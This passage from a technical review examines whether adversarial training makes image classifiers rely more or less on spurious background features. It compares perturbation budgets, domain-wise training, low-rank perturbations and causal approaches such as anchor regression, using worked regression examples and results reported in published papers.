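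This explanation is plausible but untested. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that lower accuracy is part of the reason. That is convincing for the largest ℓ∞ budget, 8/255, which lowered the Wide ResNet's ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 60.8%, but lower accuracy would explain much less at 0.5/255, where accuracy was still 75.8%. With only one network per budget, chance differences between training runs could also account for some of the smaller gaps. Training several networks at each of the small budgets would help separate these explanations.

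### What to expect in each case

With two features, whether adversarial training increases or reduces reliance on the spurious one depends mostly on how a model with ordinary training uses it. The first three rows below assume that the features have the same scale.

| After ordinary training, the model | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the spurious feature, because it reads the core feature accurately | Reliance rises | Reliance stays at zero |
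| uses the spurious feature less than the core one | Reliance rises | Reliance usually falls |
| uses the spurious feature more than the core one | Reliance falls in the regression and rises in the classifier | Reliance rises |
| uses a spurious feature much fainter than the budget, alongside a strong core feature | Reliance falls | Reliance falls, often to zero |

The first row has an exception under ℓ∞ training when there are more features. Reliance on the spurious feature can rise from zero if that feature tracks several independent core features, as the water tracked the bill and the feet.

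## Can the attacker's budget be changed so that core features win?

In the regression game with an ℓ2 budget, shifting the background by one standard deviation uses as much of the budget as shifting the body by one. If shifting the background used less, the attacker could do more damage through any weight the model puts on it, and the model should move back toward the core feature. This works in the two-feature game, but the model loses some robustness to the original attack.

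### A larger budget for the background

Let the squared budget on the background be k times the squared budget on the body. The attacker can then choose any shifts that satisfy

δ_c² + δ_s²/k ≤ ε²

The dual norm of the weights becomes √(a² + kb²), so the ridge penalty becomes λ(a² + kb²), and the best weights solve

(1 + λ)a + ρb = 1
ρa + (1 + λk)b = ρ

Multiplying the first equation by ρ and subtracting the second gives the ratio of spurious to core weight:

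b/a = λρ/(1 + λk − ρ²)

As λ grows, the ratio approaches ρ/k. With ρ = 0.8, that limit is 0.8 for k = 1 and 0.08 for k = 10.

The table shows the best weights at ε = 1. The last row is for a model restricted to the body. The "original attack" has k = 1, whatever budget the model was trained against.

| k | Weights (core, spurious) | Spurious share | Loss, no attack | Same, correlation gone | Loss, original attack | Same, correlation gone |
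|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.44, 0.25) | 24% | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| 4 | (0.51, 0.09) | 3% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 10 | (0.50, 0.04) | 0.6% | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Body only | (0.47, 0) | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At k = 10 the loss under the original attack is 0.87 instead of 0.74, so the model has lost most of the protection that the background provided. But that protection disappears once the correlation is gone, and the model trained with k = 1 then has the highest loss in the table, with or without an attack. A moderate change to k = 4, which lets the attacker move the background twice as far as the body, already cuts the spurious share from 24% to 3%.

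The designer has to decide which feature gets the larger budget, and the formula doesn't determine that choice. If the designer mistakes the body for the spurious feature, k falls below 1 and the classifier puts more weight on the background.

### Budgets based on the data

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, let the attacker make any change δ with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω determines how much changing each feature or combination of features counts toward the limit ε. They wanted to model realistic attacks on malware, credit and spam classifiers, where some features can't change freely. For example, a malicious program stops working if the attacker removes permissions it needs. In all three applications, at similar average attack sizes, training with unequal budgets protected better against realistic attacks than training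 with equal ones.

One of their rules gives each feature a budget proportional to its correlation with the label. This is sensible for their purpose, but it is harmful here because the body has the higher correlation in the two-feature game and so gets the larger budget. This makes k equal to 0.64 and raises the limiting ratio from 0.8 to 1.25, so the background ends up with more weight than the body.

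Another of their rules uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to the spread of the data:

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε²

The best weights are then θ_opt/(1 + λ), which agrees with Bhagoji and colleagues' result for budgets shaped like the data. At ε = 1 the model is (0.47, 0), the same as the body-only model. The worst attack against it moves the body by 1 and the background by 0.8, so the altered background still matches the altered body.

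This rule needs the covariance matrix but no list of spurious features. However, it only rescales the weights from ordinary training, so a model that already uses the background because it detects the body imperfectly will keep the same ratio between its weights on the background and on the body.

*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) also replaces arbitrary perturbations, in this case with plausible counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change a classifier's decision but still look like real examples. The paper reports that training on them reduces reliance on spurious correlations and doesn't require labels for groups such as "waterbird on land". It leaves higher-dimensional data to future work, and its conclusions do not extend to robustness against attacks.

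### Budgets for objects and backgrounds

For photographs, the obvious way to set unequal budgets is to outline the object. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, trained networks against attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2 on the foreground and 20 on the background. They allowed attackers bigger changes in the background because people are less likely to notice changes there, not because they wanted to remove spurious correlations. The method needs outlines only during training, and they took these from image segmentation or from predictions of where people look.

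The attacker can use both budgets in full because they are separate, which further helps the core features. In the two-feature game, two equal, separate budgets amount to an ℓ∞ budget, under which the background already gets no weight. In the ℓ∞ counterexample with the bill, the feet and the water, raising the water's budget to 1.2ε would remove its weight.

Tong and colleagues report that their networks withstood the two-budget attack better than existing defences did, and withstood conventional attacks about as well. That is a smaller trade-off than the regression game would suggest. But they measured accuracy on clean and attacked images, which doesn't show how much the networks used ordinary backgrounds.

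The budget may also have been too small. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 budget of 20 spread evenly over half of a 224 by 224 pixel image changes each value by about 19 brightness levels out of 255. This could hide ripples on the water, but it would not make a lake look like a forest.

In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) went further and set the object's budget to zero. In their experiments, they treated the middle of the image as the object. The table gives the cross-entropy loss of three small networks on CIFAR-10.

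| Training | Clean images | Attack on the whole image | Attack on the background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 54.0 | 2.96 |
| Whole image attacked | 0.40 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| Only background attacked | 0.21 | 45.4 | 0.23 |

The network trained on background attacks does as well as the ordinary one on clean images and is almost as vulnerable to an attack on the whole image. The regression game gives the same pattern. If the attacker can't attack the body, the best weights are (1, 0) at every budget, and the loss under the original attack is 1.17, well above the 0.92 of the best body-only model. Protecting the object from attack during training removes the incentive to use the background, but also the incentive to make the object's features robust.

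The attack may not need outlines to target the background. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) replaces the ℓ2 norm with LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal features, and finds that more of the perturbation then falls on the background. This doesn't show that the trained network relies less on backgrounds. One way to check might be the method in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which computes how far each input feature can change without altering a network's answer. After training with a budget of 0.1, some features could change by as much as 0.4, which suggests that the network had largely stopped using them.

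### One perturbation for a whole environment

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restrict the attacker in another way. Their training data come from several environments, such as photographs taken on grass and photographs taken on snow, and every image in an environment receives the same perturbation. They call this domain-wise adversarial training. For each environment in turn, the algorithm does the following:

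1. Take a batch of images from the environment.
2. Move the environment's perturbation one step in the direction that raises the average loss on the batch.
3. Scale the perturbation back if it exceeds the budget.
4. Add it to every image in the batch, and update the model on the altered images.

The hope is that a shared perturbation will mostly affect what the images have in common. Grass looks much the same from one photograph to the next, while the animals differ in shape, position and texture.

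Domain-wise training resembles invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for internal features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. The practical version of IRM penalizes the squared slope of each environment's loss as the model's output is scaled up or down. For a small budget ε, domain-wise training adds a penalty of ε times the length of the environment's average input gradient. Ordinary adversarial training averages the lengths of the individual gradients, so gradients that point in opposite directions don't cancel. Xin and colleagues prove that the IRM penalty is the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty. This similarity between the formulas doesn't imply that the two methods learn the same model.

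In the two-feature game, making the attacker use the same perturbation on every example does not help by itself. The model's error averages zero, so a shared shift δ raises the loss from σ² to σ² + (δ·θ)², which is at most σ² + ε²‖θ‖². Minimizing this worst-case loss is ridge regression with λ = ε². At ε = 1 the weights are (0.40, 0.24), and the spurious feature's share is slightly larger than under the ordinary attack.

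Environments can help if the model's average error m differs between them. The shared attack then turns m² into (|m| + ε‖θ‖)², which increases the penalty for such differences. If grass and snow shift the background reading but leave the link between body and score unchanged, a model that uses the background will have different average errors in the two environments, while one that uses only the true core weights will not.

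The results agree with this on coloured digits, a benchmark in which colour is a spurious feature whose correlation with the label varies between environments. Ordinary training scored 58.5%, a single perturbation for all environments 58.7%, domain-wise training 68.4% and IRM 70.2%. On NICO, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts, domain-wise training scored 72.6% and ordinary training 72.1%, a difference well within the reported uncertainty of about 1.6 points.

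In another experiment, models trained on ImageNet-9 images whose backgrounds match the class were tested on images with random backgrounds. Domain-wise training scored 72.6% and ordinary training 71.9%. The difference is about 29 of 4,185 test images, roughly the sampling error of either score. The experiment also had only one training environment, so all images shared a single perturbation and the method could not use differences between environments.

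### Low-rank perturbations

Backgrounds such as grass or snow repeat across an image, so a simple pattern can describe much of their variation. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents two methods meant to exploit this. MAT gives each environment a weighted average of 5 to 20 perturbations. LDAT gives each environment a single low-rank perturbation, which is the product of two thin matrices.

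MAT and LDAT both did much better than ordinary training on coloured digits, with accuracies of 65.4% and 52.5%, compared with 28.1%. On the other four benchmarks, average accuracy was 72.9% for ordinary training, 72.7% for ordinary adversarial training, 73.9% for MAT and 73.3% for LDAT. The training settings for the coloured digits were chosen by accuracy in the test environment, which nobody could do in a real application.

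Low rank probably doesn't explain the gains. In MAT, each perturbation must fit the budget, and the weights are positive and add up to 1, so the weighted average can be any perturbation within the budget, just as a single perturbation can. MAT changes how the attack searches, while LDAT restricts what it can find, yet LDAT had the smaller gain. The accompanying theorem shows that a lower limit on the model's reliance on the spurious feature need not keep rising as the spurious correlation gets stronger, but the reliance itself could still be large.

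The main experiments in both papers measure accuracy in new environments without an attack, so they don't show whether the models are robust to both new environments and attacks.

### When nature changes the variables themselves

A quite different game does favour core features, and does so more strongly as the perturbations grow. Suppose nature can intervene on the bird and on its surroundings, setting X_c and X_s to any values, and the score then follows from the body as before, Y = X_c + W. The model's error is

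W + (1 − a)X_c − bX_s

If a differs from 1 or b differs from 0, interventions can make this error arbitrarily large. With weights (1, 0), the error is W under every intervention, so the loss is always 0.01. These are therefore the only weights with a finite worst-case loss.

*Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (Meinshausen, 2018) and *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) connect causality with robustness in this way. Bühlmann gives two conditions for the causal weights to have the lowest worst-case error. The perturbations must not act directly on the outcome, and they must not change the mechanism that links the features to it.

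The norm-ball attacker breaks the second condition. If a bird actually had more webbing on its feet, its true score would change, but an attacker who alters only the measured webbing leaves the true score unchanged, so the measurement no longer determines it. The attack is in effect a measurement error. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) note in *Anchor regression* that protecting against independent measurement errors leads to a ridge penalty, while protecting against arbitrary interventions leads to the causal coefficients. The core feature therefore has no special status under a norm ball, because the attacker can corrupt it as easily as any other feature.

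Real interventions are rarely unlimited, so a predictor that guards against unlimited ones can be needlessly inaccurate. Anchor regression compromises by minimizing squared error with a weight γ on the part that an outside variable, such as the environment, can predict. With γ = 1 it is ordinary least squares, and increasing γ protects against larger shifts of the kind already seen across environments.

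In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, X causes Y with a coefficient of 1, and a hidden variable affects both. Ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 1.67 because X also carries information about the hidden variable. The table shows the squared error when an intervention shifts X.

| Method | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
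| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Stronger interventions move the best predictor toward the causal coefficient, whereas a stronger attack in the ℓ2 regression game moved the weights toward each feature's plain covariance with the label. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) extends anchor regression from shifts in the mean to more general changes in the noise.

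These guarantees depend on guessing the right set of interventions. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves that a predictor tuned to one set can do worse than the causal predictor if the actual interventions fall outside that set. It also shows that, for linear models, the causal predictor is the unique best choice if the interventions create unlimited variation in every direction. But in another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, where the shift affects the hidden variable instead of X, the causal predictor does worse than ordinary regression at every shift size.

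A classifier in use may face both natural changes in the scene and an attacker who changes the readings. Suppose the background can shift without limit and the attacker has the original ℓ2 budget of 1. Any weight on the background then makes the worst-case loss infinite, so the best model uses only the body and has a loss of 0.92. If the body can also shift without limit, the core weight must be exactly 1, and the loss under attack rises to 1.17.
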